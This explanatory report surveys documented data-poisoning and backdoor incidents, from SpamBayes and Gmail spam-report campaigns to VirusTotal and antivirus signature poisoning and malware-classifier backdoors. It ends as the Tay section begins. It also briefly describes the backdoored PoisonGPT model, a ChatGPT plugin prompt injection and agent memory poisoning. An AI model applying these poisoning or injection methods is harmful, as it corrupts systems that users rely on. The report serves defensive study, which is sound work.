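# Real-World Backdoor and Model-Poisoning Incidents, Sorted by Attacker Access

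## Attacker access, and what counts as an incident

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. A spam filter learns from messages people have marked as spam, and the language model behind a chatbot learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can change the examples, or the finished model, may be able to change what the system does. Security researchers call this poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

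Research on the subject has grown greatly since then. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 on adversarial machine learning, the wider field that studies attacks on such systems. Far fewer attacks outside the laboratory have been publicly documented. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the MITRE ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies in September 2025. These cover every kind of attack on AI, and some describe tests by researchers.

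### From raw data to a running model

A trained model is one or more files containing numbers called weights, along with the settings and code needed to run it. To make one, developers first gather text, images or other examples from public datasets, web pages that a program copies in bulk, and companies that sell data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these sources as openings for an attacker, because there is so much data that inspecting every sample is impractical. Someone who writes a web page may be adding to a model's training data without breaking into anything.

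Next, a training program shows the model examples and adjusts its weights a little at a time so that its outputs move closer to the wanted ones. Large language models are pre-trained on bulk text, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller dataset, and then trained on people's preferences between answers. Each round uses its own data, which gives an attacker a separate opportunity to tamper with it. Training code also depends on third-party libraries, often open source, and a person who can alter a library can interfere with the training of models that rely on it.

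Many organisations avoid the expense of training a model by fine-tuning one that somebody else has trained. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes an arrangement for image classifiers in which fine-tuning changes only the last part of the network, which picks the label. The earlier part, which turns a picture into features, stays unchanged, so tampering there can survive. Other organisations hand all of the training to a contractor. The customer can still measure accuracy on data held back for testing, but a careful attacker will avoid lowering that accuracy.

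Some companies keep a model's finished weights on their own servers and answer queries from there. Others publish the weights on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets, including altered copies of other people's models.

When a language model runs, it reads more than the user's question. A chat template, a small program shipped with the model, turns the conversation into the text the model reads, which usually includes the operator's instructions too. Many systems also use retrieval, fetching web pages or documents when a question comes in and using them to shape the answer. An outsider who controls one of those pages can influence the answer without changing the model's weights. Ordinary users can also influence a model when developers train it further on users' spam reports, answer ratings or conversations.

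### The five access tiers

An access tier is what the attacker could touch. Five of them are enough to sort the documented cases.

| Access tier | What the attacker can change | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Reports, ratings, uploads and conversations that a system learns from | Any user of the service |
| Web content | Pages and images that developers copy for training, or that a running system retrieves | Anyone who can publish or edit a page, or buy a lapsed web domain |
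| Supplied dataset | A collection of examples on which other people train | Data vendors, labellers, contributors to open datasets |
| Published model | The weights, code or chat template in files that other people download | Anyone with an account on a model hub |
| Training and distribution pipeline | Training code, internal data, operator instructions, official weights and release channels | Staff, contractors, makers of software libraries, intruders with stolen credentials |

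The tiers are ordered roughly from common access to rare access, only to sort the cases. A higher tier does not include the access of the lower ones. Uploading a model to a hub lets a person set every weight in that copy but gives them no control over the data used to train other people's models. Working on a training team does not give an engineer the ability to edit a stranger's website.

NIST instead sorts attackers by six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of inputs at the time of use, control of source code, query access, and control of the labels on training samples. This scheme suits the analysis of algorithms, but its "training data control" category is too coarse for real cases. It covers a user who clicks "not spam", the owner of a web page and a commercial data supplier, who differ greatly in how much they can change and how easily a developer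 could trace the change back to them.

### Four kinds of tampering under one name

"Poisoned model" in a press report can mean any of four things.

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites a 2018 study of the blood thinner warfarin in which small, targeted changes to biomedical data misdirected a clinical model.

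Model poisoning means changing a model's weights directly, by editing or further training, before someone else uses the model. One example is PoisonGPT, a language model that a security company modified to return a false fact. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include suppliers adding malicious code to a model. Such code works quite differently from altered weights, so it should have its own name.

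A malicious model file is presented as a model but runs or delivers ordinary malware, regardless of what its weights do. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) report in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model. Their method, tensor steganography, conceals a program in the arrays of numbers that make up the model.

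The last kind is text manipulated at the time of use, in a retrieved page or a prompt. MITRE describes a 2023 case in which an attacker could feed a malicious website to ChatGPT through its plugins, take control of the chat session and extract the conversation history, all without retraining the model. Confusingly, security catalogues call this "poisoning" too. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions that an attacker plants in an AI agent's stored memory or earlier in a conversation thread. The effect can last because the agent rereads its memory later, but the instructions are stored as text, not in the model's weights.

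### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word, pattern or condition, called the trigger, is present in the input.

An attacker can backdoor a spam filter by adding spam messages to its training data that all contain the same odd phrase and are labeled "legitimate". The filter learns that the phrase is a strong sign of legitimate mail. It still performs as well as before on everyday messages, but when the attacker later puts the phrase into new spam, the filter lets it through.

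Cinà and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from indiscriminate and targeted attacks. In their notation, the developer trains on D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D is the clean data and D_p is the attacker's samples. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker chooses D_p to raise the model's error on clean inputs in general. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few clean inputs that the attacker picked in advance. With a backdoor, the model labels a clean input x correctly but gives it the attacker's chosen label when the trigger t is added.

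Indiscriminate poisoning affects inputs generally, so a drop in measured accuracy can reveal it. A backdoor can pass an accuracy test because the test data almost certainly lacks the trigger. Large networks make this easier because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without a significant loss of performance on benign ones.

NIST points out that backdoor attacks are also the only attacks in the literature that require control both during training, to plant the behaviour, and during use, to present the trigger. An attacker can avoid the second requirement by choosing a trigger that ordinary users will type on their own.

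A backdoor is an effect that an attacker can produce in different ways, for example by poisoning data or editing weights. Plenty of poisoning also involves no backdoor. A chatbot that picks up abusive language from its users, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016, has no secret trigger.

### Grades of evidence

Hershkovitz's memorandum has a chapter on four "prominent real-world data poisoning case studies". One is Tay, a public product that hostile users acted against. Another is 2023 research on how outsiders could get altered material into Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of image links. The other two are the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites whose content may end up in training data or in retrieved answers, and the warfarin study, which is a research exercise. These cases support very different conclusions about what attackers do.

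Three grades keep such cases apart:

- An observed attack is an act by someone with a hostile or self-interested aim against a system in real use.
- A live demonstration is a test by researchers or activists on a real platform or product, made to show that an attack works.
- A laboratory experiment is an attack on a model or dataset that the researchers themselves control.

The grade describes who acted and against what, but not whether the attack had any effect. Two further questions for every case are whether the model's learned behaviour changed and whether anyone demonstrated harm.

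The answers can differ within a single case. Colter and colleagues recount the ShadowRay case, in which unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing authorisation check in Ray, a program for running computing jobs across many machines. The attackers stole sensitive information and used the hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. This was an observed attack on AI infrastructure, but Colter and colleagues mention no model whose behaviour changed. PoisonGPT's makers did alter what the model had learned, but their chief executive said it was "rather unlikely" that anyone had used it in production, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023).

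### MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database

Two public collections supply many of the known cases. The first is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional hacking, and is based on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations" by security groups (MITRE, 2023). Its core is a matrix of tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, the means of reaching them. Each case study breaks one attack into steps and labels each step with a tactic and a technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from one joint project with companies, and a move to monthly releases.

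Each ATLAS case study is labeled either "incident" or "exercise". PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record on an independent site, has the label "incident" and lists users of the message board 4chan as the actor. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* has the label "exercise" and lists the company's researchers as the actor. The label is useful but easily lost when cases are publicized. A press release from MITRE itself introduced PoisonGPT as one of several "incidents" from 2023.

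Since September 2025 ATLAS has also rated techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. These ratings nearly match the three grades of evidence, with two differences. First, a test on a realistic replica can earn "demonstrated", though it is a laboratory experiment by the definitions above. Second, MITRE (2026) rates the technique rather than each case in the current data file. For example, PromptRiskDB lists *Poison Training Data* as "realized" with three case studies, of which two are incidents and one is an exercise. A reader who sees only the rating could mistake all three for attacks.

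The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, whether or not there was an attack, and groups them by event. Most of the reports are journalism, and some cover tests. The entry on PoisonGPT, for example, reproduces Vice's article.

Neither collection can be used to estimate how common poisoning is. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all through English-language reports, and that this type of data tends to reflect reporting habits more than events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. Reports can also take months to appear, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes, and technical incidents without a human story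 may never attract a journalist.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that a case must pass to enter an incident database. Somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, the record must reach a person who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition. The biases multiply, so if half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, one in sixteen would enter the database.

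Poisoning probably goes unnoticed more often than most failures. A backdoor gives no visible sign while its trigger stays secret, and a slightly skewed model looks like an ordinary bad one. Victims may also prefer to report privately. Colter and colleagues describe a channel that MITRE opened in 2024, where trusted organisations exchange protected and anonymised reports. Deciding what counts as an incident is also partly subjective. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that people classify the same events differently, and that three of the cases it cites might not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions.

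Demonstrations don't have these difficulties. The researchers know exactly what they did and want others to hear about it, sometimes because they have a product to sell, as PoisonGPT's makers did. We would therefore expect a list to have about as many demonstrations as incidents whether real attacks were rare or well hidden.

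## Spam filters and malware classifiers misled by false reports

Spam filters and malware detectors have to learn from material that attackers supply. Spammers write much of the mail that a filter trains on, and anyone can upload a file to the services where antivirus companies collect samples. An attacker at the user-feedback tier needs no special access to do either.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how much damage a person could do to a filter just by sending email. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail ("ham") and "unsure". They assumed that an organisation trains the filter on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. The attacker chooses the body of each message but not the headers, and the filter always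 trains on the attack messages as spam. That label is correct, so the attack needs no false report and does its harm through the words in the messages.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into words and similar fragments, called tokens. For each token w it computes a raw score from four counts:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. A token found only in spam scores 1, a token found only in ham scores 0, and a token equally common in both scores 0.5.

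A raw score that rests on two or three messages is unreliable, so the filter mixes it with a starting guess x:

f(w) = (s x + N(w) P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the guess.

To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

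I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per token, and S is the same expression as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). High token scores push H towards 1 and S towards 0, so I approaches 1. By default, the filter labels a message "spam" if I is above 0.9, "ham" if I is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

An example with invented counts shows how poisoning changes these scores. Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. The word "orthodontist" appears in 20 ham messages and 2 spam, and "meeting" appears in 500 ham messages and 50 spam. Both words are ten times as common in ham, so both start with a raw score of 1/11, or about 0.09. An attacker sends messages that contain both words, and the filter trains on them as spam. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, the scores f(w) change as follows.

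| Attack messages added | Share of training set | "orthodontist" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.83 | 0.23 |

After 100 attack messages, the raw score of "orthodontist" is 5,000 × 102 / (5,000 × 102 + 5,100 × 20), or 0.83, so the word has changed from good evidence of legitimate mail to good evidence of spam. The score of "meeting" changes much less because the word appears in 500 legitimate messages. Legitimate mail contains many rare words, such as surnames, product names and places, and an attacker can change their scores with few messages.

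### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Adding a word to an attack message hardly affects the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the total score of a message that contains it. For an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best strategy is therefore to include every possible word. In practice, this becomes the dictionary attack, which puts an entire word list in each message.

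Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. One word list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another held the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate, most users would gain nothing from the filter, and a spammer would benefit if they turned it off.

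The 1% figure is a share of messages, however, and the attack messages are very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but did not consider a user who inspects the training data and removes the attack mail. A simple limit on message length would make the attack as tested much harder, though an attacker could respond with shorter lists of well-chosen words.

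The focused attack blocks one particular message. In the paper's example, a contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive competing bids sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on that spam, a genuine bid containing those names looks like spam to it.

For this test the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed the target's classification 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. So an attacker can succeed with partial knowledge of an email, but needs many messages to get that one email misclassified.

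All of this was a laboratory experiment on a real filter's algorithm, and nobody lost a contract.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues' main proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training data. For each candidate message, the defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from the existing mail, trains the filter with and without the candidate, and counts the difference in errors on the test set. The defender does this for five different draws and averages the results. If the candidate makes the filter significantly worse, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

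In a preliminary test with 120 ordinary spam messages, each dictionary attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. With a threshold between those two numbers, the method caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam.

RONI failed against the focused attack, which harms one message that has not yet arrived. The test set of old messages may contain nothing like it. A dictionary attack is easier to catch because it harms mail of every kind, so the harm shows up in any sample of old messages. RONI also requires several extra training runs per message, which take little compute for a 20-message filter but a lot for a large modern model.

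They also tried letting the filter set its own thresholds, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together without changing their order. The filter then stopped classifying ham as spam but marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Both SpamBayes attacks block legitimate mail. Spammers more often want their spam delivered, which requires the filter to train on spam labeled as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues did not test this attack but noted that it could be more powerful. A "not spam" button lets an attacker apply that label.

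Under the SpamBayes formula, a word that appears in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 ham messages has a raw score of 0.99. If spammers get another 100 messages containing that word into the training set as ham, the score falls to 0.83, and mail containing the word gets past the filter more easily.

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", according to *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview by a Google security researcher (Bursztein, 2018). At least four large malicious attempts to shift the classifier took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

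This is an observed attack with a plain motive, but its effect is unknown. Bursztein did not say how many reports or accounts were involved, how much the classifier's accuracy changed, or how much extra spam reached inboxes. Only Google has the data needed to determine the effect. There is some reason to doubt that the campaigns achieved much. Gmail combined a system that tracks senders' reputations with a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods that Bursztein did not disclose, so spammers who skewed one of these would still have had to get past the rest.

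Bursztein separates this from what he calls feedback weaponisation, in which people use reports to harm someone else. In 2017 a group from 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in the Apple and Google stores. He also found a post on an underground forum about using Google to take down a competitor. These false reports need not change a trained model, since they would also affect a ranking that only counts stars.

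### How malware labels spread between companies

Antivirus companies receive far more files than their staff can examine, so they share the work. The best-known channel for this is VirusTotal, a Google service that lets anyone upload a file. It runs each file through many companies' scanners and passes the results on to the industry.

One company's label can reach others by several routes. Companies scan suspicious files with each other's products and swap samples. VirusTotal sends companies files that their own scanners may have missed. Product tests add pressure to agree. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on Kaspersky Lab's research site Securelist, explains that testers with hundreds of thousands of files cannot check them all. They treat agreement between scanners and the reputation of the source as evidence that a file is malicious. A company that correctly leaves a harmless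 file alone then loses marks if its rivals have flagged it.

The case usually called "VirusTotal poisoning" took place on this kind of platform. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), a contribution to an early version of MITRE's catalogue, somebody had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. McAfee's team concluded that the uploader had taken one ransomware program and run it through metame, a freely available tool that rewrites a program's code into variants. Some variants no longer ran, but companies still classified them as the same ransomware.

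According to MITRE, the last step was that these samples "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to identify the ransomware family. But MITRE names no affected model, gives no before-and-after measurements, and mentions no harmless program that a scanner blocked as a result. A broken copy of ransomware is useless as a training example, but labelling it ransomware is hardly a gross error. The uploader's identity and purpose are unknown, so the case may be an attack, a test of the scanners or somebody's experiment. It is good evidence that an outsider can put odd files into shared data and get them labelled, but weak evidence that a model was poisoned.

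### Tests with harmless files

Antivirus companies had known for a decade that they copied one another's mistakes. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to label it as malware. The magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the exercise on a larger scale and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Its researchers made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the ten flagged files. Kaspersky gave the journalists the files and blamed cheap product tests for the copying. It also admitted that other scanners' detections sometimes influenced its own.

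WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post by researchers at the rival Slovak company ESET, objected to Kaspersky Lab's count. It pointed out that several of the 14 had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one product had called them merely "suspicious". Some scanners may have reacted to how the files were built instead of copying other companies. The objection has some force because Kaspersky Lab's post did not report results for the ten unflagged files, the natural comparison. ESET also found that at least two products later flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings, so the demonstration may have led some scanners to flag innocent software built the same way.

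The two companies soon reconciled. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint note on Securelist, a researcher from each company agreed that false detections spread from vendor to vendor and distort product tests.

Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a gentler version of the test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his staff had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products still flagged the files, and a week later half of all the products did, though Dr.Web's own never had. These exercises were all live demonstrations.

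### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Soon afterwards somebody exploited the same weakness without announcing it. Two Microsoft researchers, Jia and Batchelder (2013), gave the fullest account in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. They reported that on 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software began to identify three legitimate programs as malware: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its investigation found that hundreds of specially made files had entered its systems the day before.

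Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, described how the attacker took clean programs and inserted fragments of signatures, the patterns by which Microsoft and other companies recognise malware, into the part of the file that normally holds icons and text. The attacker uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many companies' products flagged the files and passed them on. Microsoft's automated system classified them as disguised malware and generated a new signature from code that the altered file shared with the clean original. When Microsoft sent that signature to its customers, it matched their genuine printer software. At least one partner that had copied the signature made the same mistake.

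The failure occurred in an automatic signature generator, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the attacker retrained a statistical classifier. The attack still had the form of data poisoning, because false examples caused an automated system to produce a wrong rule for recognising malware.

A second wave began on 29 April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia spoke in October. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files, apparently designed to have the same short numerical fingerprints as other files. If Microsoft had blocklisted a junk file's fingerprint, it would also have blocked the matching clean program. One junk file matched VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program for playing old video games, and Microsoft nearly misidentified it as malware. Two of the crafted files turned up in the August test collection of AV-Test, a company that compares antivirus products.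 The researchers thought the attacker was probing for weaknesses and might later target a chosen victim's software. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

Other companies described similar trouble. In November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. The company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote in a blog post, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015), that unknown people had been sending in altered copies of these programs for months. The company's system had stored the copies as malware, and it flagged new versions of the real programs because they closely matched those copies. AVG, a Czech company, received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, the last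 in early 2013, according to its former technology chief. Staff at Avast, another Czech company, found many doctored network drivers.

These are the best-documented poisoning attacks in the user-feedback tier. Several competing companies reported them, and Microsoft published the method. Customers could not use working software for some hours. The companies did not establish who was responsible.

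### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees that the company had secretly tried for more than ten years to make rivals' products flag harmless files as malicious. The report is available on iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said the campaign was most intense between 2009 and 2013, and named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. By their account, the company assigned researchers for weeks or months at a time to work out how competitors' software detected malware, and staff then put bad code into common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were copying his products.

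Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied all the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 exercise as a one-time experiment that it had made public, and said that it had itself been a victim in 2012. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the Reuters story mixed facts with "a generous amount of pure fiction". When Reuters prepared a second story two weeks later, based on leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate".

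The public evidence is not enough to choose between them. Reuters said that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident at Microsoft, and its two sources declined to describe any particular attack in detail. The technique they described resembles what Microsoft saw, but Microsoft had presented that technique at an industry conference in October 2013, so by 2015 someone could have known about it without having taken part. Kaspersky Lab's account of its own losses doesn't clear the company either, because it comes from the company itself.

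People in the antivirus industry were cautious about assigning blame. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's anti-malware research, had told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought repairing a system based on trust mattered more. He declined to comment on any role Kaspersky Lab may have played. Avast's chief operating officer, speaking before the allegation appeared, suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Security companies had discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the participants considered whether the attacker was a rival antivirus company or a malware author learning to avoid detection. Sharov, whose company competes with Kaspersky Lab, told KrebsOnSecurity he was not convinced that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone.

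### Backdooring a malware classifier with submitted files

The 2013 attacker made scanners block legitimate software, but a criminal would gain more by making them pass malware. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this through the same open submission channels.

In the proposed attack, the attacker gives harmless programs the same unusual combination of properties and uploads them to a sharing service, where antivirus engines correctly label them benign. A security company later trains a classifier on the labelled files, and the classifier learns to associate this combination with benign programs. The attacker then gives real malware the same properties so that the classifier will label it benign. The combination is the backdoor's trigger. As in the SpamBayes attacks, the attacker never has to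 falsify a label.

Choosing the properties is the hard part. The classifiers in the study read features from a file, such as its size or the number of sections of a certain kind, without running it. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature moves a model's decision towards "malware" or "benign". One strategy picks the most influential features and gives them values that are rare, or that the model does not strongly associate with either class, so that a few poisoned files can dominate what the model learns about those values. The other builds the trigger step by step from combinations of values that already occur in many harmless programs, so that the poisoned files look ordinary.

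The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 2,351 features per file and 600,000 labelled training files. The researchers added the trigger to malware that a clean model had detected, then measured how much of it the poisoned model still detected. When the attacker could change any feature, 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and an eight-feature trigger reduced detection from 100% to less than 3% on LightGBM, a model made of decision trees. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

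That attacker is unrealistic, because changing a feature at will may break the program. The team therefore wrote a tool that alters real Windows files and found that it could reliably set only 17 of the 2,351 features. In tests on 200 files per model, every harmless program that the tool successfully altered kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked. An attacker can discard the broken samples and use the rest.

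With 17 features, the attacker has to choose between a strong backdoor and a well-hidden one. The table gives the results for 6,000 poisoned files. The defence is an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual data points. The researchers built the neural network for the study.

| Model | Trigger values | Triggered malware still detected | Poisoned files the defence removed | Clean files also removed |
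|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare | 59% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| LightGBM | Common in harmless files | 83% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network | Rare | 41% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network | Common in harmless files | 85% | 175 | 13,289 |

Severi and colleagues stress that the well-hidden trigger defeats every defence they tried. But the attack is rather weak at this level of poisoning, as the classifier still catches more than four in five of the malicious files. The strong trigger lets roughly half of them through, but the isolation forest finds all 6,000 poisoned files if the defender first reduces the data to the 32 most important features. On the full set of features, the same algorithm finds only about 1% of the poisoned files.

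The attack also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of a small PDF dataset reduced detection of malware carrying the trigger to 21% on average, and poisoning 2% of an Android dataset reduced it to 43%. One very restricted attacker knew only 20% of the training data, designed the trigger on a different model, and used the well-hidden strategy. This attacker lowered detection by about 11% with 1% poisoning and about 40% with 4%.

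Scale is the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory. The researchers say commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Poisoning one per cent of them would take between 100,000 and several million uploads, all sharing one odd combination of properties. The March 2013 attacker needed only about 300 files because Microsoft's signature generator could create a rule from a handful of examples. A statistical classifier averages over its whole training set, which dilutes a small number of bad files. An attacker must also know which features the company's classifier uses.

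More recently, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues described an attack they call label spoofing. The attacker plants a tiny malicious-looking pattern in a harmless Android app so that antivirus engines report it as malware. Anyone who then trains a classifier on those shared labels trains it on errors. This resembles what happened to Microsoft in 2013, except that the false reports corrupt a machine-learning model instead of a signature generator. Label spoofing also threatens research datasets. EMBER, for example, counts a file as malicious when at least 40 engines on VirusTotal have reported it, but 40 reports are much weaker evidence if many of the engines have copied one another.

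It is an open question whether such attacks would succeed against current commercial detectors. Severi and colleagues trained research models on public datasets, while commercial products normally add other checks, including running a suspicious program to observe its behavior.

### Why attackers use feedback, and what limits them

Poisoning through feedback suits attackers who want to make money quickly. Clicking "not spam" and uploading files are both free. The systems retrain constantly because spam and malware keep changing, so the attacker doesn't have to wait months for a new model. Microsoft's false detections appeared one day after the crafted files. If the attack works, the spammer's next mailing reaches more inboxes, or the malware infects more machines.

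Constant retraining also shortens the time that attackers benefit. A company that notices a problem can remove the bad examples and issue a correction, as Microsoft did within hours. Spammers who want a lasting effect have to keep supplying false reports, which gives the defender more chances to notice them.

The simplest protection is to limit how much any one person can contribute to the training data. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. A hundred thousand clicks from one account then have little effect, so the attacker needs many accounts. Underground forums sell accounts and internet addresses in bulk, so the limits make poisoning more expensive but still possible. Bursztein considers the wide use of rate limits a major reason for that trade.

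He also recommends two checks before a newly trained classifier goes into service. Engineers can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. They can also require it to correctly classify what he calls a golden dataset, a fixed, carefully chosen collection of normal content and known attacks. The second check resembles RONI but tests a whole round of training instead of one message at a time. Like RONI, it will catch a general decline in accuracy but will usually miss a backdoor.

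Bursztein advises services not to penalize users automatically when other users report them. Attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. A service should first judge whether the reports are genuine, then weigh them with other evidence.

Delay also helps. Attackers learn by trying something and watching the result, so Bursztein advises services to reveal as little as possible and to reveal it late. An antivirus company could also wait before training on a new label, since, as WeLiveSecurity noted, a wrong detection may disappear once an analyst checks the file. But malware often circulates only briefly, so a company that waits too long will protect its customers only after the threat has passed.

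After 2013, antivirus companies mostly tried to rely less on each other's detections. Microsoft changed how its automated system counted other companies' detections, required a stronger fingerprint match and began to ask where shared samples came from. AVG's former technology chief said that the bad samples stopped after the company installed special filters and improved its detection engine. VirusTotal (2015) began to mark files from trusted software makers and to report mistaken detections to the antivirus companies. After one week, with Microsoft as the only participant, this had corrected more than 6,000 false positives. Sharov said that no company can collect all the clean files in the world. Lists of trusted files are least likely to include software from small developers or tools that businesses write for their own use, so they protect well-known programs best.

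## Chatbots steered by their users: Tay and later systems

A chatbot that learns from its users can repeat their worst remarks in public, under its maker's name. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that ran for about 16 hours in March 2016. Hostile users did target Tay, but there is little evidence that they changed what it had learned, even though security catalogues and textbooks present it as a model that users poisoned.

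### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. Its research division and Bing search team had built the bot to imitate a 19-year-old American girl and chat with people aged 18 to 24. They started it off with anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in WGBH, 2016).

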